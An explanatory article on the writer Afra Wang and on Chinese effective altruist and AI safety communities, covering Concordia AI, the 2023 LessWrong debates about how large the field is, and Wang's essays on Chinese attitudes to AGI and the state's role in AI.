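# Afra Wang on effective altruists and AI safety communities in China

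## Afra Wang and the Chinese groups before she wrote about them

Afra Wang is a Chinese-born writer who works between London and the San Francisco Bay Area. She writes in English and Chinese about the technology cultures of China and Silicon Valley. Her subjects include Chinese followers of effective altruism (EA), a movement that began in Britain and the United States and uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. She also writes about Chinese researchers and organisers who work on AI safety, the effort to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. These circles overlap and had existed for several years before she wrote about them.

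### Wang's career and standpoint

Wang grew up in China and spent much of that time online. In a 2026 interview, Made in China Journal's *Dancing in China's Digital Space*, she remembered long hours on the chat program QQ and on internet forums, when the Chinese internet was still fairly free. She also remembered that in 2003 an airline employee at Beijing airport could not print her boarding pass because the typing software lacked the rare character Zhao in her name. Until then, the computer had seemed all-powerful to her. She traces her interest in technology's blind spots to that day.

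Wang trained as a historian. According to an early biography at ChinaFile, where she had been an intern, she was studying for a master's degree in international history at Columbia University and researching the Sino-British negotiations of 1982 to 1984, which settled the return of Hong Kong. The Women's Media Center also names the London School of Economics, and lists articles she wrote for the Chinese website of the *New York Times* about Chinese students abroad after Donald Trump's election and about her first protest march. In March 2018 she and some friends founded Loud Murmurs, a Chinese-language podcast on American popular culture. She now co-hosts CyberPink, whose hosts describe themselves as being at the intersection of China and America.

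Wang worked in the technology industry after her history degree and before the essays. She spent five years in Silicon Valley across AI, media and crypto, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's profile, *Afra Wang*. The host of Sinica Podcast's *Afra Wang on the Morning* said six years, and added that she had run newsrooms there and turned to independent writing full time in 2025. Her newsletter, Concurrent, covers AI in China and the United States, and she has also written for *WIRED*, *Asterisk* and the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. In the autumn of 2025 she reported in Concurrent from a gathering of AI insiders in Berkeley, and a month later she profiled a programmer working from Beijing apartments. Few people who write about Chinese AI for American magazines could report both stories without an interpreter.

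Her two fellowships are also relevant to interpreting her work. The Roots of Progress Institute belongs to a movement that regards technological progress as a good to study and promote, and its profile describes her as examining which institutions "enable—or constrain—innovation". The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a British centre for research on how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. According to GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2026*, fellows choose their own topic and work with a supervisor from the centre's network, and alumni have gone on to Western governments and to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. So she was free to choose her questions, but her colleagues mostly started from the Western debate about AI risk.

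Wang's host institution, GovAI, has a more direct tie to one of the main organisations in her field of study. GovAI's *Brian Tse* lists Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, as an affiliate. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance and on contact between Chinese and foreign experts. The tie probably made introductions easier, but it could also lead a writer to see the Chinese scene through the people in it who are best connected abroad.

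In an interview with the *Made in China Journal*, Wang objected to the question "can China innovate?" for its assumption that innovation comes from a lone genius in a Californian garage. She argued that putting existing parts together well is innovation too. When asked bluntly whether AI is inherently anti-democratic, she joked about "playing Tai Chi" and answered indirectly, by discussing the internet and open-source software, which people had once believed to be inherently democratic.

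### What the terms mean

80,000 Hours is a British careers-advice organisation that helped to start the effective altruism (EA) movement. Its *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks* describes the EA approach as an attempt to help all people equally, find the most effective ways of doing so, and justify each judgement with evidence. Effective altruists first became widely known for advice on giving to charity, especially to global health programmes. Many later gave priority to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

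This is how EA became concerned with AI. If companies build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work, they will need a way to ensure that it pursues the goals they intend. Researchers call this problem alignment. Rationalists, the community around the forum LessWrong, overlap with EA and worried about it early.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official usage it also covers control of content. When a Chinese official calls for AI *anquan*, it is often unclear whether they mean protection against a runaway system or against a chatbot that brings up a banned subject. Translators have to choose between the two English words. In 2021 the Chinese scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, with colleagues, published an article whose title is known in English as "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks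 of Artificial General Intelligence". The article is about alignment, although the English title suggests hacking. In 2022, replying to jskatt's forum question *Does China have AI alignment resources/institutions?*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI wrote that the article's summary of possible solutions drew on *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about AI far more capable than people.

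### Caution about translation, and small groups

Cuevas (2023) reports in *State of the East and Southeast Asian EAcosystem* that Hong Kong's EA group began at the University of Hong Kong in 2015 and that 107 people had taken its introductory programme since 2020. The organisers registered the group as a company in July 2023 so that they could apply for charitable status.

On the mainland, leading Western organisers deliberately held back. Benjamin Todd (2018) argued for delay in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had lived in China for almost a year and spoke basic conversational Chinese. He worried most about "lock in", meaning that a first impression is hard to undo. Many people in Britain and America still thought 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning money to give away, years after its staff had begun saying otherwise.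 A mistake could do more harm in China, because censors might step in. 80,000 Hours added that a blacklisting would be nearly irreversible.

Todd's linguistic examples are the most concrete part of the argument. The first Chinese translation of "effective altruism", *youxiao lita zhuyi*, used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not welcome. One proposed translation of "existential risk", *shengcun weiji*, differs by a single character from the Chinese name of a computer game. The content was also a problem. Much English EA material urged donations to charities in Africa, but Chinese philanthropy rarely goes abroad, and the government forbade foreign nonprofits to raise funds in China.

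He proposed building a local movement from scratch, through conversations with a few well-chosen people. Its writers might quote Mozi, a Chinese philosopher of around 400 BC who taught concern for everyone, instead of Peter Singer, whom English authors quote. Organisers would start writing materials only once they had a community of about 100 people, and would test the drafts privately first.

Letian Wang, a Chinese effective altruist living in Australia, broadly agreed but saw two difficulties. The first was that ideas don't stick well without something to read. A small set of professionally translated texts might therefore help even a private group, though the likely first recruits, students at elite universities, could read English anyway. The second, more serious difficulty was that the Chinese government closely watches recruitment by foreign social movements, even though Todd treated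 personal contact as the safe course. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told Letian Wang that police monitored their meetings and kept them under 20 people. Letian Wang said it was a guess whether the police would treat effective altruists the same way.

Todd later moderated his view. He wished he had stressed the importance of expanding into new languages, provided a capable native-language team led the effort, and he praised the Tianxia Fellowship in China as an example. He thought the original post had been somewhat influential, since people still asked him about it.

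The groups that did form were small and kept to themselves. 80,000 Hours mentioned a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese speakers, with meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. The Tianxia Forum, an online discussion board, admitted people who had spent about 20 hours on existential risk and related ideas and either spoke Mandarin or devoted at least a fifth of their working time to China. For the mainland, Cuevas lists only the China Global Priorities Group, whose organisers ran discussions and looked for talent. Cuevas also notes that some organisations in the region had asked to stay off the list, so any outside count of these people is likely to be low.

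Arghya, who founded a student group at New York University's Shanghai campus in September 2022, describes it in detail in *Retrospective case study of community building landscape*. The organisers called their eight-week course the Arete Fellowship and kept EA vocabulary out of the advertising. Of the 12 participants in the final semester, nine attended every meeting, about four pledged part of their income to charity or took a trial pledge, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety. The students rated the course 9.6 out of 10. But members of the committee that approves campus clubs worried about foreign influence because the group had ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford. The university's administration also pressed the organisers to merge with an existing club, and to hold their activities off campus or work with professors. The group paused indefinitely. Some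 participants had wanted to carry on, but Arghya advised them to reconsider, fearing that others would misread them in a setting where students had to watch what they said.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI grew out of the same network that had advised against outreach. Its founder, Brian Tse, graduated from the University of Hong Kong and worked as an investment banker at J.P. Morgan, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025). He and Todd then wrote the original version of the 80,000 Hours article on China, *Improving Sino-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks and other key problems* (Todd and Tse, 2018). They urged readers to become specialists who could link Chinese and Western experts, a description that closely fits Concordia AI's work.

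By 2022 the organisation had run what Ng called the first lecture series on AI alignment in China. The speakers she named, including Paul Christiano, Max Tegmark and Rohin Shah, all worked abroad, and the staff translated some alignment texts into Chinese to publicise the talks. Todd had wanted to postpone this sort of translation, but these texts were technical material for a technical audience, and nobody had to be persuaded of altruism. In the same discussion, jskatt argued for putting AI safety before altruism, saying that a person can see why AI might be dangerous without first accepting a philosophy of doing good.

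Concordia AI soon translated in the other direction too. The first issue of its English newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, pointed readers to a new website with writings on AI risk by leading Chinese thinkers.

### The LessWrong dispute of 2023

In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, proposed rules for generative AI, and some Western readers took them as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit AI. A LessWrong user called Lao Mein, writing from China, thought this naive. Lao Mein's *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* (2023) argues that the rules were domestic regulation aimed at stability and that the community barely existed. The Chinese EA and rationalist forums consisted mostly of expatriates and people outside China, who wrote in English and repeated Western ideas. The one significant organisation, Anyuan (known in English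 as Concordia AI), did only field-building, which means recruiting, training and connecting people so that a research area can grow. Chinese effective altruists had been doing this for five years or more, but Lao Mein could find nothing that deserved to be called a field. Lao Mein knew of only one group doing technical alignment work, and its founder paid for it himself.

The post also claimed that most Chinese people find it childish to want to change the world. A commenter who had not lived in China since 2015 disagreed, saying that many young people, both online and in the commenter's own circle, valued equality, freedom and altruism. The commenter also thought it unfair to say that Chinese organisers were merely hoping a field would emerge, and cited an interview about AI safety with the magazine *Sanlian Lifeweek*, which had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments.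 Another commenter, who argued for living in China for 20 years, estimated that there were about ten field-builders and blamed slow progress on a lack of money and people.

In May, Lao Mein published a second post, *AI Safety in China* (2023), which contains the lines people remember. Lao Mein's "best guess" was that 10 to 20 people in China had jobs in AI safety, most of them expatriates and most of them effective altruists, and that fewer than ten worked on technical alignment. Lao Mein called EA "a toxic brand in China" and blamed the idea of altruism itself. The post recommended that AI safety drop its association with EA and pay researchers well, since colleagues who heard about AI risk tended to find it interesting and ask about the salary. One reader suggested that many Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed to act for the common good. Another thought the language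 barrier explained most of the gap.

All of this rests on personal observation. Lao Mein had worked at small companies, had one semester of graduate study and cited no surveys. One reader of the first post complained that it contained almost no evidence. The estimate of 10 to 20 also depends on what counts as AI safety. Ng had written a year earlier that many Chinese safety researchers worked on robustness (making systems reliable) and interpretability (understanding their inner workings), and few of them would have appeared on an EA forum.

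The *Sanlian* interview is weaker evidence than it looks, because WeChat publishers can choose which comments to display. It was also about AI safety, which Lao Mein agreed was not a strange idea in China, and readers could welcome AI safety without welcoming EA. The Shanghai course comes closer to testing the cultural thesis, since its students liked EA ideas under another name, but they were a dozen volunteers at a half-foreign university.

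A commenter on the May post asked whether Lao Mein had noticed that some big names from China had just signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces Chinese interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and says that statement and the international AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 helped draw in senior figures. Lao Mein had been judging the field mainly by its forums. A year later, the summary of Carnegie Council's interview with Ng and Tse, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), described the work as "much more advanced in China than is generally appreciated". Concordia AI had an interest in that description, but Lao Mein, who wanted funding to enter the field, also had an interest in calling it empty.

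## Her essays on Chinese AI culture, 2025 to early 2026

Between September 2025 and February 2026, Wang published essays on the technology culture in which Chinese safety researchers work. Most of the people in them are engineers and founders. In *Topology of "China AI"* and *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, she asks whether people in the Chinese industry expect superintelligence, which bears on AI risk because someone who doesn't expect it has little reason to fear losing control of it. She also reported from a conference in Berkeley that safety advocates attended. In her other essays from these months, she writes about books, industrial strength and public enthusiasm for AI, and much less about risk.

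The mood she describes comes in large part from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company whose cheap, capable models shook the American stock market in early 2025. In "DeepSeek and Destiny", published in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 4 March 2025, Wang and Lily Ottinger wrote about how the company's success had revived talk of *guoyun*, or national destiny.

### The "faith gap"

*Topology of "China AI"*, published in Concurrent on 11 September 2025, is a conversation with H, an engineer who leads an open-source project at one of China's largest technology companies. Wang met him in Shenzhen while touring with several American technology writers, and later interviewed him by phone for three hours. She says that she heavily restructured the conversation and that it has the limits of a single voice. Many of its most quotable claims are H's, though readers could easily mistake them for Wang's.

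The title comes from her friend Du Lei, an investor, who had remarked that the American and Chinese AI industries have different shapes. H described the Chinese one as seven overlapping circles:

- universities and academic societies
- the big technology companies
- industry bodies, many of them backed by the government, which set standards
- large research institutes
- open-source foundations
- start-ups and their investors
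- DeepSeek, in a circle of its own

People who belong to several circles carry information between them. H said that American firms quickly line up behind a leader such as the chip designer Nvidia, while the Chinese circles offer more variety but coordinate badly, so the government has to settle on a direction. None of the seven circles is a safety circle, but that is weak evidence about AI safety in China, because Wang had asked about funding, talent, culture and the government's role, and a field of a few dozen people would be unlikely to appear in such a broad overview.

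H thought Westerners misunderstood the state's role in Chinese AI. He said ministries had been collecting the industry's opinions and drafting AI policy well before DeepSeek's success, and that experienced officials know too much control kills an industry. He also said that DeepSeek needs approval from the propaganda department of Hangzhou's Party committee for what it tells outsiders. He attributed this more to rivalry between regions protecting their own star companies than to orders from Beijing. As an example, he said Guangdong officials had visited the home town of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, to ask why he had not set up his company in his native province. Wang could not confirm the story but included it as an example of insider rumour. Du Lei later told her something similar, that China's local governments behave much like Silicon Valley's big venture capital firms, and she published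 the comparison in *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)* on 31 March 2026.

Wang's own main claim, near the end of *Topology*, is that few people in China seem to her to believe in AGI, by which she means superintelligence. She thinks founders who use the word are probably after prestige or subsidies. In her account, people in Silicon Valley talk about technology as a force with its own direction, an idea she takes from the American writer Kevin Kelly. People in China treat it as an instrument, and ask whether a product can ship, make money or serve a strategic goal. She calls this difference a "faith gap".

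She put all of this to H in one long question and asked whether he agreed. He agreed completely and could think of perhaps one real believer, Liang. Even Liang believed in AGI as an engineer would. He was sure it would need a "sparse" design, in which only a small part of the network works on any one task, much as the brain uses very little energy. Because Wang's question was leading, H's answer doesn't add much to her own impression. In a footnote she cites two American analysts, Julian Gewirtz and Matt Sheehan, who had found a similar lack of interest in AGI in the Communist Party and its latest AI policy.

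The word "faith" also covers both hope for AGI and fear of it, which matter separately for safety. Wang names Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the American writer who has long warned that AI could destroy humanity, as people who treat AGI with religious fervour. Both think AGI is coming, but Hassabis is building it and Yudkowsky wants it stopped. So a Chinese engineer who doesn't share the faith may lack the hope, the fear or both, and *Topology* doesn't separate these cases.

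H's own history fits the thesis awkwardly. He deleted Zhihu, a major Chinese question-and-answer site, after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and spent countless hours on LessWrong instead. He recalled that practitioners then had not yet developed "today's 'AI doom anxiety'", which implies that some have since. Unfortunately, Wang did not follow this up in the published conversation, though it is the closest H comes to describing how his colleagues feel about the danger.

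### Superintelligence at Alibaba

The faith gap seemed to narrow thirteen days later, on 24 September 2025, when Eddie Wu, chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba, devoted his speech at its annual Yunqi conference to artificial superintelligence (ASI). In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, written the same day, Wang (2025) called the speech the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached the idea.

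Wu laid out three stages. AI first learns from human writing, then acts in the world by using tools and writing code, and finally improves itself. To improve itself, it would need raw data from the physical world instead of people's second-hand summaries, and it would have to retrain its own models from what it learned. His example was a carmaker whose AI designs next year's car directly from all its vehicle data, without customer surveys or brainstorming. Alibaba would invest 380 billion yuan over three years to build the infrastructure.

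Self-improvement is also the step that worries many safety researchers most, since people might lose the ability to check or correct a system that keeps rewriting itself. In the transcript Wang published, Wu promises new medicines, clean energy and travel between the stars, but never mentions accidents, misuse or loss of control. Wang noticed how much he had borrowed from what she calls Silicon Valley's "apocalyptic optimism", but she did not remark on his silence about the risks. A reader could fairly conclude from the speech that a Chinese company could adopt the belief in superintelligence without the fear that often goes with it in California, but Wang does not draw that conclusion herself.

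Earlier in the essay, when discussing existential risk, she writes that China has no public figure like Yudkowsky or Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who became a leading funder of alignment research. She explains in a footnote that she means "prophets" who are half technical and half moral. Her claim is about public roles, so it does not conflict with the fact that several Chinese scientists had by then expressed worries about AI in journals or joint statements.

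Wang gives two explanations for the absence of such prophets and does not choose between them. One is the practical culture she had described in *Topology*, reinforced by China's strength in manufacturing, which draws founders towards hardware and consumer apps. The other is political. In 2020 Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, criticised China's regulators, and the stock market listing of its sister company Ant, which would have been the largest in history, collapsed soon afterwards. Regulators then cracked down on ride-hailing and tutoring companies. The founder of the delivery company Meituan got into trouble over a Tang dynasty poem that readers took as criticism of the state. After that, Wang says, many founders were afraid of saying the wrong thing in public.

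If Chinese technologists are silent out of fear, outsiders can infer little from their silence about what they privately believe. The same is true of DeepSeek if H is right that a propaganda department clears its statements. Neither Wang nor H applies this point to AI risk, but it weakens any argument that public silence shows private indifference.

ChinaTalk's host introduced a shortened version of the essay, *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, and thought that investors' appetite for AI spending probably explained Wu's change of tone more than conviction did. Helen Toner of Georgetown University told NBC News, in *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in superintelligence.

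Wang came back from five weeks in China that August and September with doubts of her own. She saw a "DeepSeek AI air conditioner" that looked like any other air conditioner. At a government-led business accelerator in Shanghai, a "smart mirror" checked whether visitors had put on their sunscreen evenly. She thought such products existed mainly to satisfy policy directives and funding requirements. When she asked a professor about the city's vast, half-empty "AI Town", he answered, "It's just real estate." These are some of her best observations, and they support the narrower claim in the faith gap, that much Chinese talk of AI is a way of getting money.

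### Berkeley, and what the founders read

Wang wrote about the American side of the comparison in "The Room Where AI Happens", published on 10 October 2025. The essay covers how people at a conference called the Curve thought about China, creativity, writing and when AGI would arrive. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025) announced the conference for 3 to 5 October at Lighthaven, a cluster of converted houses in Berkeley. Eli Pariser, in *What I Saw Around The Curve*, counted about 350 guests, including laboratory leaders, safety activists, lobbyists and journalists.

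When Wang saw Ben Buchanan, a former AI adviser to President Biden, across a table, she decided that this was "the room where it happens". Anton Leicht singled out that moment in *A Coalition For The Future*, his account of the same weekend. He wrote that people who expected very fast progress spent three hours going over scenarios with a sceptic, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In the back rooms, guests discussed a bargain in which Congress would regulate the safety of the most advanced models and in return override the states' own AI laws.

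In Shanghai, Wang had seen "AGI" on a human-sized sign in a public square, one of a row of AI buzzwords, and remarked that the term read very differently there. The contrast with Berkeley is vivid but uneven, because the Curve's organisers had picked their guests for their interest in the future of AI, while the signs belonged to a business accelerator. A meeting of safety researchers would be a closer Chinese counterpart to the Curve.

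Wang looked for the roots of the difference in books. *The China Tech Canon*, her essay in the magazine *Asterisk*, which she announced on 22 October 2025, responds to *The Silicon Valley Canon*, in which the writer Tanner Greer described what the American technology elite reads. Wang finds no single Chinese list, because founders differ too much by generation and in their relations with the state, but she finds layers of reading that many of them share.

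The most visible influences are American. Lei Jun, who founded the phone maker Xiaomi, lost nights of sleep as a student in 1987 over a history of the first personal computer companies. Others swear by the investor Peter Thiel or a biography of Elon Musk. She also finds a less visible "red canon" headed by Mao's *Selected Works*, which managers use as a handbook for running large sales forces. They turn his advice to surround the cities from the countryside into a plan to win small towns first. A "grey canon" of Confucius, Laozi and the Legalist Han Feizi shapes ideas of rank and authority. Founders also love Jin Yong's martial-arts novels and Liu Cixin's science fiction, including his idea of the universe as a "dark forest", where civilisations hide from one another or strike first because none can trust the rest. Businesspeople and officials now use the phrase for their own rivalries.

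Kevin Kelly's popularity in China complicates the faith gap. Wang had used his idea of technology as an autonomous force to sum up the Californian attitude. Yet she reports that he has a far bigger following in China than in America, and that the creator of the messaging app WeChat thought no product manager's education complete without Kelly's *Out of Control*. She attributes this to how easily his vision blended with official talk of "indigenous innovation". Chinese readers may have put his grand theory to practical use, but they can hardly lack a taste for such theories if they embraced his, so the difference between the two cultures must lie elsewhere.

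*The China Tech Canon* does not discuss AI risk, and none of the books Wang lists is about it. This shows only that such books are not among the ones founders like to mention, since the Chinese scientists who wrote about alignment in 2021 had certainly read Nick Bostrom. Wang does not say whether the dark forest inclines its readers towards caution about AI or towards racing to build it, and any answer would be guesswork.

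### The Industrial Party and the AI New Year

In *Topology*, Wang complained about a "cult" on Zhihu whose members saw manufacturing power and self-sufficiency as the answer to everything from geopolitics to quarrels between the sexes. They belong to the Industrial Party (*gongye dang*), an online current, not a political party, that regards engineering and industry as the source of national strength. She later wrote about the Industrial Party in an article for *WIRED*, published by late January 2026, on its favourite novel.

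*The Morning Star of Lingao* is a huge, collectively written online story about modern Chinese people who travel back in time to Ming-dynasty Hainan and start an industrial revolution. Wang first heard of it from Chinese cryptocurrency enthusiasts, who admired it as an experiment in working without a boss. She told Kaiser Kuo (2026), in *Afra Wang on "The Morning Star of Lingao"*, that it is badly written and half misogynist, and that the word "greatest" in *WIRED*'s headline was ironic. She took it seriously because of its readers, mostly male engineers and programmers who see themselves as pillars of the country's rise.

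The plot is based on an old question, which the two also discussed, of why China did not industrialise first after leading the world in technology for centuries. Its later weakness left a lasting sense of vulnerability and a determination never to be weak again. The novel replays that history with modern technical knowledge added, and the outcome changes. If China suffered because it lacked industry, then engineers are the people who can bring it what Kuo called "salvation". Wang put it more mildly, saying that the book has the energy people craved while China was building and urbanising fast, and that America could perhaps use some of the same spirit.

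To someone who learned from history that backwardness is the main danger, a proposal to slow AI down may sound like a proposal to be weak again. Kuo and Wang also discussed the 2011 Wenzhou high-speed rail crash. Kuo describes the debate over it as the one that defined the Industrial Party, so the movement took shape partly in a dispute over a technological disaster. Extending this history from railways and steel to the control of AI is an inference from Wang's material and should not be credited to her.

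She also thinks the Industrial Party movement's moment has passed. She told Kuo that China is a "postindustrial party society now", in which young people are tired of striving and swap tips on how to do less work without being fired. Her view complicates using the movement to explain current Chinese attitudes to AI. She asked the novel's main author about AGI in an interview she published on 17 March 2026 as "First, Dig the Latrines".

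Wang's "An AI-Maxi New Year", published on 18 February 2026, describes enthusiasm for AI during a Spring Festival "drenched in AI", with robots on stage at the televised gala and a short film by the director Jia Zhangke. Jia made the film with Seedance 2.0, an AI video generator, and TechRadar's *The internet says Hollywood is cooked* (2026) describes it as much better than the usual output of such tools. Linda Zhang's *Spring Festival Gala Centers High-Tech Again* (2026) reports that the gala featured humanoid robots and comedians who presented technology as a possible remedy for China's social and demographic problems. Zhang treats the broadcast as a guide to the Communist Party's priorities for the coming year. On that reading, the robots are better evidence of how the Party wants people to feel about AI than of how viewers felt, and viewers who enjoyed them may still worry about where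 the technology is going.

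## Her accounts of Chinese effective altruists and AI safety researchers

Wang writes little in Concurrent about Chinese effective altruists or safety organisations. The twelve pieces she listed there between October 2025 and September 2026 cover founders, novels, robots, programmers and the Chinese internet, and no title or summary mentions either group. In *Mandate of AI*, Wang (2026) reports on visits to almost every major Chinese AI laboratory but does not mention Concordia AI or any similar organisation. She also does not explain there how the groups formed, who joined them or who paid for them. Her reporting deals more with why the researchers who build Chinese models rarely discuss the models' dangers with outsiders, and whom they expect to think about those dangers instead.

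### An engineer who debates on LessWrong

Wang comes closest to portraying a Chinese rationalist in H, the engineer she interviewed for *Topology of "China AI"*. In the morning he scrolls through X, debates on LessWrong and drives to work, where he uses English more than he did as a student in California. He treats *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book about minds and self-reference, as scripture. Wang writes that apart from geography he could be any engineer at Anthropic or Google, and assumes that "countless versions of H exist throughout the country".

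Wang bases that assumption on one unusually cosmopolitan man. But H apparently came to LessWrong from Zhihu, not through the fellowships and personal introductions that organisers of the Chinese groups relied on. If many engineers came the same way, a count of those groups' members would miss them. Wang doesn't estimate how many such engineers there are, and people can read LessWrong without accepting its views on AI risk.

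### What researchers told her in April 2026

Wang met far more researchers on a nine-day tour of Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen at the end of April 2026. A group called SAIL organised the tour for writers, researchers and podcasters, and Wang was the only participant who had grown up in China. At nearly every AI company, the visitors sat in a conference room for a long, formal question-and-answer session, a poor setting for learning what anyone privately feared.

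Many of the researchers seemed to her to focus on the technology with "almost monastic intensity". Their Californian counterparts often see themselves as also responsible for considering the fate of humanity, a responsibility Wang calls "the mandate of AI", but these researchers did not seem to. When the visitors asked researchers about their goals, they kept hearing the same modest answer, "I want AI to replace myself." Founders of robotics companies said they wanted to solve the labour shortage.

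Wang hears "the wisdom of what not to say" in these answers. She thinks that in front of foreigners who may write everything down, the safest future to describe is one in which you are redundant and your product serves the state's plans. She may be right about the tone, but a prediction of redundancy is less modest when it comes from an AI researcher, because an AI that replaces AI researchers can also improve itself. Wang doesn't remark on this or report whether anyone asked a follow-up question.

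She also does not report any researcher on the tour talking about alignment, extinction or loss of control, so *Mandate of AI* contains no Chinese vocabulary of AI risk. The hard questions she lists herself are social ones about jobs, inequality and human meaning, which would arise even if people kept full control of the technology.

Wang says that Americans coin the vocabulary of AI while Chinese researchers "are still patiently taking notes". Her examples include "vibe coding", or programming by describing to an AI what you want, and "Constitutional AI", Anthropic's method of training a model to follow written principles. Constitutional AI is a safety technique, but Wang cites it only to show who has the power to name things.

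Chinese readers may come across safety material while trying to learn how capable a model is. When DeepSeek released its V4 model shortly before the tour, Wang found that people online were instead discussing Anthropic's 245-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and safety test results. According to Wang, they wanted to work out how advanced the model was because they had no access to it. Some of them presumably read the safety results too, but she doesn't say what they thought of them.

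Her account of the tour also complicates the "faith gap" she had described earlier. Eight months after H could name only one likely believer in AGI, Wang names three founders who have publicly claimed to be building towards it: Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI and Yan Junjie of MiniMax. Whatever the founders' motives, talk of AGI had become common enough among company leaders that the researchers' modesty needed a separate explanation.

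### Why they leave the question to the state

Nathan Lambert, an American researcher on the tour who works on open models, thought Chinese researchers were humbler, more willing to do unglamorous work, and much less likely than Americans to have well-developed views on how AI might affect the economy or, in the long run, society. Wang agrees with the observation but objects to attributing it to a Chinese engineering temperament, because she considers that cultural essentialism.

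Her own explanation is political. She argues that every society settles who may define the future long before it settles who will build it. In Silicon Valley the industry defines the future, especially its richest leaders, while in China the state does and treats the AI industry as one of its instruments. "The companies build," she writes. "The state then decides what it has been built for." National plans already set out what AI is for, such as raising productivity across all industries, so under an unwritten social contract the hardest philosophical and economic questions belong to the state and the academic institutions it funds and endorses.

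Wang was in a traffic jam on Beijing's Fifth Ring Road when she thought of comparing the AI industry to the city's traffic. Closed compounds for officials and embassies block much of Beijing, so drivers have to go around them. She thought the industry moved fast but also followed routes that others had laid out.

She has good evidence that the state sets the routes AI companies can take. Just before the tour, Chinese regulators had blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and had tried to shed its Chinese origins through a company in Singapore. A national fund for financing the chip industry had become DeepSeek's lead investor, the fund's first investment in a company that builds large models. One founder told her that his company had to buy Huawei chips but didn't use them.

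All this concerns ownership, money and equipment. It doesn't show an official telling researchers to stay out of questions about the fate of humanity, and Wang doesn't claim to have heard of such a case. She infers the social contract from what people didn't say, so her inference depends on whether she read their silence correctly. The case of the founder with the unused chips also suggests not taking the state's control too literally, since his company complied on paper and did as it liked.

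Her account of Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, gives some support to both explanations. The engineers there, she writes, had a habit of not making more of themselves than the work required. The company was about to raise around $610 million on the Shanghai stock exchange, but when the visitors joked that one of its earliest engineers should buy a nice car, he didn't respond. That sounds much like the humility Lambert described. Asked why he builds humanoid robots, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, gave his usual answer, that it makes money. Yet in *Topology* Afra Wang had remembered him talking with "burning idealism" about using robots to terraform the Earth. Since he has talked about his work in such different ways, he is probably choosing his words, as her explanation would predict.

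Wang could have further tested whether caution in front of foreigners explains the silence about risk. The visitors privately rated the laboratories' atmosphere. Researchers spoke openly at some and carefully at others, and one laboratory felt like a state-owned enterprise. If the explanation is right, researchers at the more relaxed laboratories should have said more about risk. Wang declines to name the laboratories and doesn't compare their answers, so readers can't check.

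If Wang is right that companies leave the large questions to the state and its academics, most people who study AI's dangers are probably in universities and state-backed institutes, and a tour of companies would miss them. In describing the industry, H named two such institutes, the Zhiyuan Institute in Beijing and Peng Cheng Lab in Shenzhen, which take on government missions but depend mainly on companies and universities for support. Wang's silence about safety researchers in *Mandate of AI* is therefore poor evidence that there are few of them.

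### Instrument or agent

Wang also draws on Zilan Qian, who read a draft of the essay and whom Asterisk's *Contributors* lists as a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab. Qian distinguishes two pictures of AGI. People in Silicon Valley imagine recursive self-improvement, in which AI software repeatedly builds better AI. Chinese thinking tends towards an embodied intelligence that has to deal with the physical world to mean anything.

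In Wang's reading, the difference is also political. Recursive self-improvement makes AI the agent of its own future and the laboratory its steward, whereas embodied AI remains a tool that people use in factories, hospitals and weather forecasting, so a state can fit it into a plan much more easily.

This may be her most useful idea for understanding attitudes to AI risk, though she doesn't develop it that way. Someone who pictures AI as an instrument will naturally worry about defects and misuse, while the fear of losing control to AI assumes that it is an agent. A Chinese official or engineer could therefore take *anquan* very seriously and still find the Californian fear of losing control strange.

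However, Eddie Wu's speech at Alibaba had combined the two pictures, so they do not divide neatly into Chinese and American. A self-improving system that learned from the physical world would still raise the problem of how to control it.

### Civil society, patrons and imported ideas

Wang attributes Silicon Valley's sense of responsibility partly to its "vibrant civil society", as well as to its enormous capital and its certainty of being the protagonist of history. She says little directly about how China compares. In November 2025 she had written about how Chinese readers abroad debated Dan Wang's book *Breakneck*, and her summary of that essay lists "civil society's collapse" among the subjects they discussed. It is hard to start any movement in a country with few independent associations. But in *Mandate of AI* she does not describe the authorities obstructing a safety group, say that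 censors suppress discussion of AI risk, or discuss Chinese distrust of effective altruism.

In *China OS vs. America OS (2026 version)*, Wang told two investor friends that a researcher's university, adviser and patron determine access to computing power, capital and local government support, especially in Beijing. One of them, Du Lei, agreed but thought Silicon Valley was much the same. He estimated that only a few hundred people in the world know from experience how to train a model on ten thousand chips, and that most of them are linked as teachers, students or former colleagues. Investors can't judge this skill, so they go by pedigree. None of the three applied this to safety research, but a researcher who wanted to study the largest models would presumably need the same patrons, and a newcomer from a student discussion group would have none.

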